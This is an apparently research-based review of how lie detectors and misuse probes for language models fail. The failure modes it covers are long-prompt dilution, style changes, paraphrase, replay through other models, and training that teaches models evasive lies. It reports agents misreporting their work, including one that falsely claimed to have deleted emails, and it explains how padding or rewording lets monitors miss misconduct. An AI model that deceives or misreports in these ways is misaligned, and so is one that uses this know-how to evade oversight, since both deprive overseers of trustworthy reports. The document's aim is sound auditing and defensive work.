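Some misconduct involves no statement to examine at all. An agent that switches off a log and never mentions it has told no lie. If an auditor treats a lie detector as a detector of misconduct in general, every such case counts as a miss. Let $h$ be the share of misconduct that involves no lie, and suppose that the detector flags those cases no more often than benign ones. With a miss rate $m$ for lies and a false-alarm rate $f$, the negative likelihood ratio for misconduct as a whole is

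$$\frac{(1-h)\,m + h\,(1-f)}{1-f}$$

If $m$ is 4%, $f$ is 1% and half of all misconduct involves no lie, the ratio is 0.52, so a negative result lowers the probability of misconduct from 10% to 5.5%. A perfect lie detector would lower it only to 5.3%.

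## Detectors tested on rewritten, longer or otherwise altered inputs

A detector can also fail when the misbehaviour stays the same and only its wording or the surrounding text changes. An edit can leave a lie intact but remove what the detector relies on, such as a turn of phrase, a tone or a high share of suspicious text. The score may then fall below the threshold.

### Short attacks in long prompts

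Kramár and colleagues tested Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini on cyberattack prompts of fewer than 10,000 tokens and on much longer ones. These probes are meant to detect users' requests for help with cyberattacks, not misbehaviour by the model, but length could affect lie-detection probes in the same way. To make each long attack prompt, the researchers had Gemini recall several code repositories related to a harmful request, then placed the request before the code, after it or just before the last repository. Harmless long prompts, made in a similar way, averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

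The linear probe that averages over all tokens missed 13.69% of the short attacks and 99.13% of the long ones. (The percentages fit a set of 231 long attacks, of which the probe caught two.) Suppose a harmful request has $k$ tokens with an average score of $h$, and the other tokens in a prompt of $n$ tokens have an average score of $b$. The score of the whole prompt is

$$s = b + \frac{k}{n}(h - b)$$

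If the request has 50 tokens with an average score of 3.0, the surrounding code averages −0.5 and the threshold is 1.0, the probe flags the prompt only if the request makes up more than 43% of it. So 67 tokens of code are enough to hide the request. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the request raises the average by only 0.0002. A lower threshold would hardly help, because the averages of harmless codebases probably differ by far more than that.

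An attention probe uses a weighted average instead, with learned weights that are larger for the tokens most relevant to the decision. It missed 9.98% of short attacks and 87.88% of long ones. A token's weight grows exponentially with its relevance score, but enough code can still outweigh the request. If each token in the request scores 5 points higher than a token of code, it gets about 148 times the weight. A 50-token request then has 89% of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but 0.8% in a prompt of 900,000.

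Training the attention probe on long inputs cut its miss rate on long attacks to 1.34%. In the example, the request would need a lead of about 10 points to get half the weight in the long prompt, and training only on short prompts does little to teach a probe such a large gap. However, the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens did not fit in the training hardware's memory, and training cost 22 times as much as on short inputs.

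The long attacks used different harmful requests from the short ones, so they could also have been harder to recognise. That doesn't seem to be the main reason for the misses, because several other probes caught nearly all of the same long attacks.

### The price in false alarms

These other probes avoid dilution by scoring a prompt on its most suspicious part instead of averaging over all of it. One is a linear probe trained in the ordinary way, but it keeps a running average of the token scores, in which each new token counts for half, and uses the highest value that average reaches. Others use the score of the highest-scoring token, or the ten-token window described earlier.

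| How the probe combines token scores | Misses, short attacks | Misses, long attacks | False alarms, harmless long prompts | False alarms, harmless security conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average of all tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% | 8.20% |
| Linear, highest running average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% | 75.41% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.28% |
| Attention in training, highest token in use | 8.35% | 0.0% | 43.97% | 70.49% |
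| Highest token for each of 20 sets of weights | 9.51% | 0.0% | 82.14% | 9.84% |
| Highest weighted average over ten tokens | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% | 11.48% |
| Attention, trained on long inputs | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% | 4.92% |

The two linear probes show that the individual token scores contained enough information to catch most long attacks, but averaging all of them hid it. Taking the highest score instead makes false alarms more likely on longer prompts, because they contain more harmless tokens that could score high. For example, if each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, the chance of a false alarm is 0.1% for a prompt of 1,000 tokens and 59% for one of 900,000.

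A probe that misses nothing can give very informative negative results even if it raises many false alarms. But the probe with 20 sets of weights leaves only 18% of harmless long prompts unflagged, so an auditor would rarely get a negative result. The ten-token window is a much better compromise. It needed no long training inputs, and Kramár and colleagues chose it for their further experiments.

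The paper says that the attention probe flags too much on long inputs, but these results show a great many misses and no false alarms on harmless long prompts.

A detector can still miss many inputs of a type that was in its training data. The probes' training data included conversations that begin innocently and become harmful over several turns. Because the harmful intent emerges gradually, these conversations may contain no short passage that is clearly suspicious by itself. In testing, the averaging linear probe missed 63.32% of them and the ten-token window missed 26.25%. The running average missed only 5.41%, but it also flagged three-quarters of the harmless security conversations.

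### Text monitors and cascades on long inputs

Some text monitors also get worse on long inputs, even though they don't average token scores. With the same detection prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's miss rate rose from 11.37% on short attacks to 55.41% on long ones, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 8.58% to 6.06%.

*The Oversight Gap* (2026) found a similar split among text monitors on agent transcripts of 2 to 64 turns. When monitors judged a single transcript, accuracy stayed near 50% at every length because the task was impossible by design. When they had a pair of transcripts and a rule for judging them, average accuracy declined smoothly with length, but none of the seven monitors followed that average. Two were nearly perfect on short transcripts and barely better than chance on long ones, and the drop could not be predicted from their results on short transcripts. An auditor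 therefore has to test the particular monitor in use on long transcripts.

Kramár and colleagues also combined a probe with a text monitor in a cascade. The system treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is below a lower limit and as harmful if the score is above an upper limit. Only prompts with scores in between go to the monitor. Sending 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than using either the probe or Flash alone, and a cascade could beat Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost.

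The paper says the cascade misses fewer attacks than the monitor alone, but the plot it cites shows the weighted error. That error gives the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic, so it could fall even if the miss rate rose. The error bars are also wide.

The lower limit matters most when interpreting a negative result, because the monitor never examines prompts that score below it. If dilution pushes 88% of long attacks below that limit, the cascade misses at least 88% of them, even if the monitor is perfect. An auditor who knows only that the system includes a strong language model could easily overlook this. Recording whether each negative result came from the probe or the monitor would help, since the two have different miss rates.

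### A change of style

Unlike added length, an instruction about style changes the original words. Kumar studied this with probes for deception by the model itself, using four sizes of Gemma 3. The probes were trained on the model's replies to factual questions, given after a system prompt asking for either honest or deliberately false answers. Each probe used the activations at the last token of the reply. On new questions from the same dataset, the AUROC was at least 0.998 for every model size.

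Kumar then added a sentence to the system prompt asking for a reply in one of eight styles, such as that of a pirate, Shakespeare or a five-year-old child. Each style had 200 honest and 200 deceptive replies. The mean AUROC fell to 0.652 for the 1B-parameter model, 0.759 for the 4B, 0.609 for the 12B and 0.485 for the 27B. The 27B probe did no better than chance, even though the instruction to lie was still there and the styles were not designed to evade detection.

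To test a remedy, Kumar trained new probes on plain replies plus four of the styles, then tested them on the other four. For the 27B model, the mean AUROC on the unseen styles was 0.983, compared with 0.921 for a probe in the same experiment that had no style training. The improvement from style training therefore appears much smaller than a comparison with the earlier figure of 0.485 would suggest.

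| Mean AUROC on the four unseen styles | 4B model | 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, plain training | 0.778 | 0.485 |
| Second experiment, plain training | 0.916 | 0.921 |
| Second experiment, plain training plus four other styles | 0.979 | 0.983 |

At 27B, the more varied training accounts for only 0.062, about an eighth, of the apparent gain of 0.498. Kumar attributes the difference between the two plain probes to a change from layer 27 to layer 34. The 4B results have a similar mismatch, which Kumar does not explain. On the robotic style, the plain probe scored 0.542 in the first experiment and 0.993 in the second. A change of layer is a plausible cause here too, but Kumar reports one only for the 27B model.

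Kumar had suggested that larger models follow style instructions more faithfully and so overwrite the features the probe uses. Kumar concludes that more varied training removes the problem. The plain probes in the second experiment do not fit this account well, because they score about the same at both model sizes. The larger model's apparent disadvantage had therefore already disappeared before the style training.

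If the layer does explain the difference at 27B, validation on plain replies would not have helped a developer choose it, because the AUROC on those replies exceeded 0.996 at every layer past the first 30% of the network. A probe at one of these layers might still perform at chance when the style changes.

The style training may still be worthwhile. If scores for honest replies and lies follow bell curves of equal width, and the threshold flags 1% of honest replies in the new style, a detector with an AUROC of 0.921 catches about 37% of lies and one with an AUROC of 0.983 catches about 75%. These estimates are rough because the AUROCs are averages over four styles. They also assume that the auditor resets the threshold for the new style. Kumar did not measure how many lies the original threshold would miss.

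### Detecting the instruction to lie

In Kumar's data, the models gave the correct answer despite the instruction to lie in 29% to 41% of cases, depending on the model. For the 27B model, the probe had an AUROC of 1.000 on lies that contained a wrong answer and 0.998 on failed lies that contained the right one. For the 4B model, the figures were 0.998 and 0.999.

A detector of false statements should have given the failed lies much lower scores. The probe's scores evidently did not depend on whether the reply was false, and a simple explanation is that it detected the instruction to deceive. Kumar points out that it may instead have detected an intention to deceive, which the model could have even when it fails to produce a false answer. Distinguishing these explanations would require lies that the model was not instructed to tell.

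Kumar sorted the replies crudely, counting a lie as successful if the exact text of the correct answer was missing. One reply that correctly named World War II counted as a successful lie because the answer key had "WWII". Some "successful" lies were therefore true answers, which would make successful and failed lies look more alike than they are. This doesn't explain the high scores on the failed lies, though, since those replies did contain the correct answer.

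If the probe detects instructions to lie, a negative result would be weak evidence about a model that lies without being told to. Training the probe on several styles would not necessarily help, because it might just get better at recognising the instruction in any style.

Kumar also tested how well the probes transferred between three datasets: the factual questions, role-play scenarios and MASK examples in which a model's answer contradicts its estimated belief. Each cell gives the AUROC for the 4B model, then for the 27B model.

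| Training data | Tested on factual questions | Tested on role-play | Tested on MASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 0.998 / 1.00 | 0.512 / 0.460 | 0.215 / 0.147 |
| Role-play | 0.874 / 0.774 | 0.982 / 1.00 | 0.854 / 0.222 |
| MASK | 0.327 / 0.402 | 0.488 / 0.502 | 1.00 / 1.00 |

Every probe is almost perfect on its own dataset, but several do worse than chance on another. An AUROC of 0.147 means the probe ranks about 85% of pairs the wrong way round. The 4B probe trained on role-play transfers well to both other datasets, but its 27B counterpart does not.

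Kumar attributes the poor transfer to a real difference between the kinds of deception, because changing the layer did not improve it. However, the layer check first repeats the transfer tests at the original layers, and its averages don't match the main results. At 27B, the off-diagonal cells average 0.418 in the main results but 0.602 in the check. Kumar does not explain the discrepancy, which weakens the evidence against the layer as a cause.

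### Surface patterns

Some detectors respond to wording that happened to accompany the misbehaviour in training. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) argues this about probes for malicious user requests. As with the Gemini probes, the evidence concerns misuse of a model rather than misbehaviour by it.

In the 2025 preprint of the paper, Wang and colleagues trained classifiers on the last-token activations of seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Accuracy was at least 98% on new examples from the datasets used in training, but the classifiers caught only 0% to 43% of the harmful requests in two collections not used in training. One classifier for Gemma 3 27B caught none of the requests in one collection but flagged about 10% of harmless instructions from another dataset, so a negative result from it would slightly *raise* the odds that a request was harmful.

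Wang and colleagues tested what the classifiers had learnt by having GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request with something innocent while keeping the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The classifiers still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless requests. When GPT-4o rephrased these requests to remove the original pattern, the classifiers flagged at most about 17%.

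The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of safe questions that contained alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process". A simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases was over 95% accurate on most of the familiar datasets, so high accuracy on familiar data doesn't show that a probe recognises anything beyond wording.

The experiments with altered wording measured false alarms, not misses. They suggest that a detector could miss a harmful request that lacked the familiar pattern, but testing this directly would require rephrasing the harmful requests themselves. The two unfamiliar collections provide miss rates, but they changed the topics as well as the wording.

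Wang and colleagues' conclusion that probes learn surface patterns *rather than* harmfulness may also be too strong. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) compared probes for harmful requests with a classifier that uses only the prompt's text. The probes' AUROC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher on a test set whose safe prompts deliberately contain alarming words. It was 0.03 to 0.20 higher on another test set, where the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. These probes apparently used some information beyond the words, but still relied partly on how harmful a request sounded.

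Kumar's results suggest that the probe may be using a different shortcut by detecting the prompt. A classifier based on word counts performed close to chance or worse on the honest and deceptive replies, so vocabulary alone doesn't explain the probe's near-perfect scores. Comparing a probe with a simple text classifier can therefore rule out some dependence on wording, but not dependence on the prompt.

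### Paraphrase and translation

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) reports the largest effect of paraphrase on a probe for dishonest models. Zolfaghari fine-tuned two versions of each of five base models (1.4 to 9 billion parameters), one on correct answers and one on plausible wrong answers. Linear probes distinguished the two versions' activations with an AUROC above 0.999. The AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 when Zolfaghari replaced words in the questions, changed their structure or translated them into another language and back.

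Zolfaghari concludes that the probes depended heavily on the phrasing of the questions, but other results in the paper make this hard to accept as the full explanation. For four of the five models, the same kind of probe had an AUROC above 0.99 on an entirely different set of questions. It would be odd for a probe tied to phrasing to do well on new questions but fail on familiar ones with a few words replaced. The three kinds of rewriting also lowered the AUROC by almost the same amount, although replacing words should usually change a question less than restructuring it. Some other difference in how the paraphrase test worked may have caused part of the drop.

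The probe may also have detected differences between the two versions that were unrelated to honesty. Zolfaghari found that probes could almost perfectly distinguish two models whose fine-tuning data did not differ in honesty. The study also does not claim that the models trained on wrong answers knew the right ones, so their wrong answers may not be lies in Cooney and colleagues' sense.

*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested truth probes on true and false statements that had been altered without changing their meaning. Every type of probe tested became less accurate as the statements looked less like the models' training data, across all the models and datasets in the study. Some lie detectors use the same approach, although a probe that separates true statements from false ones is not a deception detector.

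The evidence on other languages is more encouraging. In *Rift* (2026), a deception probe trained on English lies had an AUROC of 1.0 on lies in four other languages, even with prompts of matching length. This suggests that the signal does not depend on English vocabulary. But the model was prompted to lie, so the probe may have detected the instruction to lie, as Kumar's probe seems to have done. Auditing a translated transcript is also a different problem, because the activations come from a model processing the translation, not from the model that told the lie.

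None of these studies compared a detector's miss rate on a model's lies before and after paraphrasing or translating them. There appears to be no published measurement of this for probes or text monitors. The comparison would be fairly simple, since the label stays the same as long as the rewriting preserves the meaning.

### Quantisation and summarised reasoning

Quantisation stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, which slightly changes the model's activations even when the text is identical. A probe trained on the full-precision model therefore receives different inputs when it is run on the quantised one.

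*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) tested probes for behaviours such as refusing requests and exposing private information. It found that fine-tuning on top of a quantised model hurt the probes more than 4-bit quantisation alone. This result does not give a miss rate for a lie detector on a quantised model, and no one seems to have published one.

Replacing the subject model's reasoning with a summary is a more serious alteration for a text monitor. The reasoning monitor's lead on Cooney and colleagues' trained lies depends on the presence of the incriminating sentence, which a summary might omit. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) warns that a summary may also leave out hesitation, backtracking and self-correction, and may make the reasoning appear more coherent than it was, but the paper does not measure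 these effects.

Summaries can leave out much of a model's reasoning. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) found that the summaries displayed for Claude models were about a fifth as long as the underlying reasoning, and one summary covered only the formatting of the answer to a maths problem.

No study appears to have directly measured how summaries affect a monitor's miss rate for lies, but a hypothetical calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a monitor with access to the full reasoning catches 80% of lies, in each case only because of an incriminating passage. If the summaries omit that passage in half of those cases, the miss rate rises from 20% to 60%. The summaries might be otherwise accurate, and an auditor could not tell from them alone that anything was missing.

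Outside evaluators may have more access than ordinary users, so their monitors may have received more than summaries of the model's reasoning. But a miss rate measured on full reasoning applies to their results only if their monitors also received the full reasoning.

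## Inputs from another model or of unknown origin

An auditor may have the complete text of a transcript without reliable information about which model produced it, what the system prompt contained, or whether the model's developer had already used a detector in training. These gaps matter most for activation probes, because activations depend on the model's weights and on everything in its context as it generated the text, including any hidden reasoning.

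An auditor who has the model's weights and the context can recover the activations almost exactly by running the text through the model again. If the text's author is unknown or is a closed model such as Gemini, the auditor can only run the text through another model, a method called replay.

### Replaying a transcript through a second model

Write $T$ for the text, $\phi_B(T)$ for the activations of a second model $B$ as it processes that text, and $g$ for the probe. The score is

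$$s = g\big(\phi_B(T)\big)$$

The author affects this score only through the text. If one model lies and another is sincerely mistaken, but both write the same words after the same visible context, replay gives them the same score. For example, the model organism that secretly assumes a user is female writes that it has no information about the user's gender. An ordinary model could write the same thing honestly, and the difference would be in the two models' weights.

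Replay can still work if the text itself contains evidence of the lie, and *AgentDecept* tests such a case. Its agents carry out everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps, under pressures such as a conflicting order or a corrupted file. A language model judge compares each agent's report with the record of what it did. The researchers replayed Gemini transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash, an openly available model, and trained probes on the activations at one layer. Each trajectory's score is the highest probe score among the tokens the agent wrote.

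| False alarms allowed per neutral turn | Falsification caught, of 37 cases | Any of three kinds of deception caught, of 39 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 (18.9%) | 7 (17.9%) |
| 2% | 21 (56.8%) | 14 (35.9%) |
| 5% | 37 (100%) | 29 (74.4%) |

The AUROC was 0.979 for falsification and 0.943 for all three kinds together. The detection rates are imprecise because there were only 37 cases. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 9% to 34% for the 18.9% rate and 41% to 71% for the 56.8% rate.

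The false-alarm rates are per turn, but the AUROC limits the rate per trajectory, assuming it compares whole trajectories. At the 2% setting, any honest trajectory the probe flags outscores at least the 43.2% of deceptive ones it misses. If $x$ is the share of honest trajectories flagged, then $0.432x$ can't exceed 1 minus the AUROC, which is 0.021, so $x$ is at most about 5%. A negative result then lowers a 10% prior to just under 5% at the 2% setting, and to between 8.3% and 8.5% at the 1% setting.

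These results support only the claim that GLM's activations, as it processes an agent's transcript, contain a signal associated with what the judge labelled falsification. They don't show that the probe detects anything about Gemini's internal state. Falsification here means an explicit claim contradicted by the record. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its query quota and deleted no emails, but reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. Another model can detect that contradiction without any information about Gemini's intentions.

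The AUROC also partly measures agreement between two models, as it did in Hopkins and colleagues' tests. Concealment and equivocation, which can leave less evidence in the text, account for only two of the 39 cases. The results include no comparison with Gemini's own activations, so they don't show how much replay loses.

Replay has had more favourable results in studies of hallucination. Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026), in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, ran finished text through seven open models and used the models' activations to find unsupported content. AUROC differed by only 2.3 percentage points across the models, although the largest was eighteen times the size of the smallest. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, report that probes trained on one model can find invented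 names, dates and citations in another model's output.

An invented citation is false regardless of which model wrote it, so a second model may have all the information it needs to recognise the error. But if a model lies about its own goals, the fact that would expose the lie may exist only in that model's weights. Success at detecting hallucinations is therefore weak evidence that a detector will catch lies of this kind.

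*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* comes closest to a direct comparison. Its researchers fine-tuned models and scored the new models' replies using the original models' activations. Retraining the probe on a fine-tuned model's own activations did not noticeably change the share of replies that were deceptive and unflagged. But this was an easy case for replay, because the model supplying the activations was an earlier version of the one that wrote the replies, and every lie contradicted something in the conversation.

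### Moving a probe to another model

Sometimes an auditor can run the model that wrote a text but has no labelled examples from it. Reusing a probe trained on another model would then save a lot of work, but copying the probe's weights fails because the same position in two models' lists of activations can represent unrelated things. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) moved ordinary probes between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The probes performed at chance, even though the two models have the same number of layers and activations per layer.

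Their alternative is to describe each input by its relation to a fixed set of reference texts, or anchors. If $h(x)$ is a model's activation for input $x$ and $h(a_i)$ its activation for anchor $i$, the new coordinate is the angle between them:

$$r_i(x) = \arccos\!\left(\frac{h(x)\cdot h(a_i)}{\lVert h(x)\rVert\,\lVert h(a_i)\rVert}\right)$$

Both models process the same 300 or 600 anchors, so coordinate $i$ has the same meaning in each. If one model's activations were a rotated copy of the other's, every angle would be the same in both. Probes that used these angles kept, on average, at least 85% of their AUROC's margin above chance when moved from one model to the other. The tasks covered trivia, unsafe content and the correctness of maths solutions, but not deception.

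Some transfers failed completely, which the average obscures. When Bakker and Louizos moved maths probes to GPT-OSS-20B, the AUROC was about 0.52, while a probe trained on that model reached about 0.79. On one trivia dataset, every probe moved to Llama 3.2 3B was close to chance, although that model's own probe worked well. A transferred probe can therefore miss a signal that is clearly present, and the result looks the same as if there were nothing to find. Bakker and Louizos also found that transfer reduced the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate more than it reduced AUROC.

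*Rift* applies a similar method to prompted lies, using 48 anchors, and reports that a probe built on Qwen detected deception in Phi-3 and SmolLM2. But it calls its check for prompt length across these model families "mixed", so the probe may have partly tracked length.

Internal signals of truthfulness seem to transfer better between related models. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) scores how well attention heads, which are components of a model's layers, indicate whether an answer is true to its context. When scores were transferred between the unrelated models Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, their correlation with the receiving model's own scores was 0.10. Rotating one model's coordinates to fit the other's raised the correlation to 0.31, still lower than between models in the same family.

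*Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) fits maps between two models' layers and uses them to transfer a hallucination probe from one model to the other. All of these methods require activations from both models, so they don't help when the model that produced a transcript is unknown.

### Updated versions of the same model

A model's name may not be enough to identify it, because developers keep fine-tuning models after release. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* retested probes trained on two open models after 12 kinds of model update, without changing the probes. None of these probes was designed to detect misbehaviour by the model.

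Quantisation alone reduced the AUROC by 0.05 or more in about 2% of tests. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of tests and left the AUROC below 0.70 in about one in seven. The drop in AUROC also understated some losses in detection. Across all updates, the median AUROC of the probes for high-stakes requests fell by only 0.014, but their median detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by 11.7 percentage points.

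The information was usually still in the activations. New probes trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Another repair, which needed no labels, was to run the old and new versions on the same prompts, fit a map from the new activations to the old ones, and apply the old probe to the mapped activations. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, but the standard was lenient. A case counted as repaired if it regained half of the lost AUROC or if its AUROC rose above 0.70.

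It is unclear whether refitting a probe to the right version of the model would work for misbehaviour that the fine-tuning itself introduced. Cooney and colleagues trained new probes on each of their model organisms and still got results close to chance for some. Refitting removes one cause of misses, but there may be others.

### On-policy and off-policy training data

A detector's training text can also come from another model. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* uses conversations in which the system prompt contains sensitive facts and the reply is either truthful or deceptive about them. Its off-policy replies come mostly from frontier models. For the on-policy versions, the subject model wrote both kinds of reply, and another model checked them.

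Detectors trained on off-policy replies did worse on on-policy ones. At high detection rates, they flagged more than half of the truthful replies from an 8-billion-parameter model. Detectors trained on on-policy replies and used on off-policy ones did nearly as badly for a 70-billion-parameter model. Detectors trained and used on off-policy text performed best, perhaps because those replies were shorter and cleaner. Performance therefore depended on whether the training text matched the text being examined, not on whether it was on-policy. However, the on-policy lies were still ones the models had been instructed to tell.

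These mismatches appear as false alarms because the researchers chose thresholds that reached a given detection rate. An auditor usually fixes the false-alarm rate instead, and the same overlap between lies and honest replies then appears as misses. The research organisation FAR.AI, in its summary of *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, gives figures that allow a rough conversion. They come from detectors moved between datasets, a related kind of mismatch. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a detector that catches 90% of lies at false-alarm rate $f$ will, at a 1% false-alarm rate, catch

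$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(0.90) + \Phi^{-1}(1-f) - \Phi^{-1}(0.99)\big)$$

| Subject model | Detector's training data | False alarms when it catches 90% of lies | Estimated detection rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Same dataset | 0.3% | 96% |
| Llama | MASK | 3.7% | 77% |
| Llama | Simple true and false statements | 14% | 51% |
| Qwen | Same dataset | 1.9% | 85% |
| Qwen | MASK | 43% to 67% | 7% to 19% |

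The same training data gives a fairly good detector for Llama and a very poor one for Qwen. If the auditor doesn't know which model wrote a transcript, the miss rate could be 23% or more than 90%.

### When a detector has helped to train the model

If a developer used a detector's verdicts in training, a later lack of flags may mean that the model became honest or that it learnt to lie in ways the detector misses. The detector becomes less useful even if the model doesn't adapt to it. Suppose a model lies in 10% of its replies and the detector catches 80% of those lies. If training replaces every flagged lie with an honest reply and changes nothing else, the model then lies in 2% of its replies. The model has improved, but the detector misses every remaining lie, so its published miss rate of 20% no longer applies.

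Training can also encourage new lies that the detector is less likely to flag. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied when this happens. In their set-up, a cheap reviewer tends to prefer plausible lies to the truth, while an expensive reviewer recognises lies but examines only flagged replies. The resulting rewards are 2 for an unflagged lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a flagged lie. If the detector flags a lie with probability $d$, the expected reward for lying is

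$$2(1-d) - d = 2 - 3d$$

This is higher than the reward for honesty only if $d$ is below one third, so a model that told typical lies would earn more reward by being honest if the detector caught 60% of them. Yet models trained with detectors that caught less than about 70% of lies went on to lie in more than 85% of their replies. They had evidently moved towards lies that the detector caught less often than average.

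The outcome depended on three conditions:

- **The detection rate.** Training with a detector that caught 95% of lies produced a model that lied in 8% of its replies. With a detector that caught 57%, the figure was 93%.
- **The amount of exploration.** These models learnt by trying out several replies and receiving a reward for each. Models that learnt only from fixed pairs of replies lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates.
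- **Closeness to the original model.** Training can penalise a model for moving away from a trusted reference version. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought lying close to zero, while under a weak one about 90% of replies were unflagged lies. The penalty mattered much less when the detector caught about 90%.

Many of the evasive replies scored below the threshold but well above honest ones, so an auditor with access to the scores could have become suspicious. But a deceptive reply can also score lower than a truthful one. In an example from *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, a deceptive reply scored 0.0009, while a truthful reply to the same question, from another training run, scored 0.0043.

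That study repeated the experiment on larger models. With a detector that caught 99% of lies, the share of replies that were deceptive and unflagged fell from 34% for a model with 1 billion parameters to 14% for one with 405 billion. The improvement with size was clear only for detectors that caught at least 80% of lies. The larger models tended to start from more honest reference versions, which explains part of the improvement.

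The 14% figure is compatible with the detector's 1% miss rate, which describes lies in the dataset, not the lies that the model told after training. The researchers also evaluated every model at one fixed threshold, which was probably stricter than the one used in training, so the detector might have flagged some of the missed lies at the original threshold. Even so, an auditor who applied the 1% miss rate to the trained model could be badly wrong.

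Neither study covers lies about hidden goals, because every lie in them contradicts the conversation. The studies' conditions are a reason to ask a developer which detectors influenced its training data or rewards, and how. Cundy and Gleave also recommend keeping some monitors out of training.

### Drawing a conclusion about an unknown source

When the source is unknown, an auditor can calculate a separate result for each possibility:

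1. List the plausible sources, including different versions and training histories of the same model.
2. Give each source a prior probability of misbehaviour and a miss rate or range. If nobody has tested the detector on that source, the upper end of the range is 100%.
3. Calculate the probability of misbehaviour after the negative result for each source, using the upper end of its range.
4. Report the highest probability and the source that produced it.

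The priors need separate estimates because models differ greatly in how often they deceive and in what way. In *AgentDecept*, the judge found deception in 114 of 459 trajectories from Gemini 3.1 Pro and in none of 472 from Claude Opus 5. Nearly all of the classified cases of deception from GLM 5.3 FlashX were falsification, but five of the nine from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash were concealment, which a falsification probe might miss.

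Suppose an auditor replays an unsigned agent transcript through the *AgentDecept* falsification probe, at the setting that caught 56.8% of cases, and gets no flag. Access records show that the transcript could have come from any of four sources. The priors below are the benchmark's deception rates, measured on tasks designed to put agents under pressure. The false-alarm rate is 5% per transcript. The fourth source is hypothetical, and the example assumes the probe's Gemini results hold for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

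| Plausible source | Prior | Highest plausible miss rate | Probability of deception after no flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.8% | 59%, from the confidence interval | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15.0% | 100%, untested | 16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.7% | 100%, untested | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, fine-tuned using this probe's verdicts | 24.8%, assumed | 100%, untested | 26% |

The auditor should report that the probability of deception could be as high as 26%, because the author may be a model trained against the probe, and for that source the negative result provides no reassurance. An auditor who can estimate how likely each source is may also report a weighted average, but should give the worst case beside it.

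One objection is that this procedure will always produce a discouraging answer, since anyone can imagine a source that the detector never flags. The auditor therefore needs a rule for leaving sources out. Let $\delta$ be the total probability, after the negative result, of all the sources left out. Then

$$P(M \mid N) \le \max_{\text{listed sources}} P(M \mid N, \text{source}) + \delta$$

If access records reduce the probability of the fine-tuned version to 2%, the auditor can drop it from the list and report an upper bound of 17% + 2% = 19%. Evidence about a transcript's origin can therefore lower the bound more than a better detector would.

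$\delta$ can change quickly when one unknown author wrote a whole set of transcripts. Suppose the fine-tuned version never triggers the probe, while the other sources are honest and each of their transcripts has an independent 5% chance of triggering it by mistake. One of those sources would produce 100 transcripts with no flags about 0.6% of the time. After 100 unflagged transcripts, the probability that the author is the fine-tuned version rises from 2% to about 78%, so the auditor can no longer leave that version out.

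## Checking whether a detector works on the inputs at hand

For three of the four possible sources of the unsigned transcript, the highest plausible miss rate was 100% because nobody had tested the probe on them. An auditor who has or can make examples of misbehaviour may be able to lower that limit by testing the detector on inputs like the ones in question. Other checks don't need such examples, but they mostly measure something other than the miss rate.

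### Positive controls

A positive control is a known case of misbehaviour that an auditor puts through the same process as the real inputs, to see whether the detector flags it. If someone translated the real transcripts, shortened them and replayed them through a second model, the controls need to go through the same steps in the same order, and the detector needs to use the same threshold. A control added after the translation step can't show whether translation makes lies harder to detect.

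Suppose the detector catches all $n$ controls. The 95% lower bound on its detection rate is the rate at which a perfect score would have only a 5% chance:

$$d_{\min}^{\,n} = 0.05, \qquad d_{\min} = 0.05^{1/n}$$

The last column gives the probability of a lie after a negative result, assuming a detection rate equal to that bound, a 10% prior, and a 1% false-alarm rate.

| Controls, all caught | Lower bound on the detection rate | Probability of a lie after a negative result |
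|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 4.8% |
| 14 | 81% | 2.1% |
| 29 | 90% | 1.1% |
| 59 | 95% | 0.55% |
| 299 | 99% | 0.11% |

If the detector misses one of the 59 controls, the bound falls to about 92%. An auditor who wants to allow for one miss and still claim 95% needs 93 controls.

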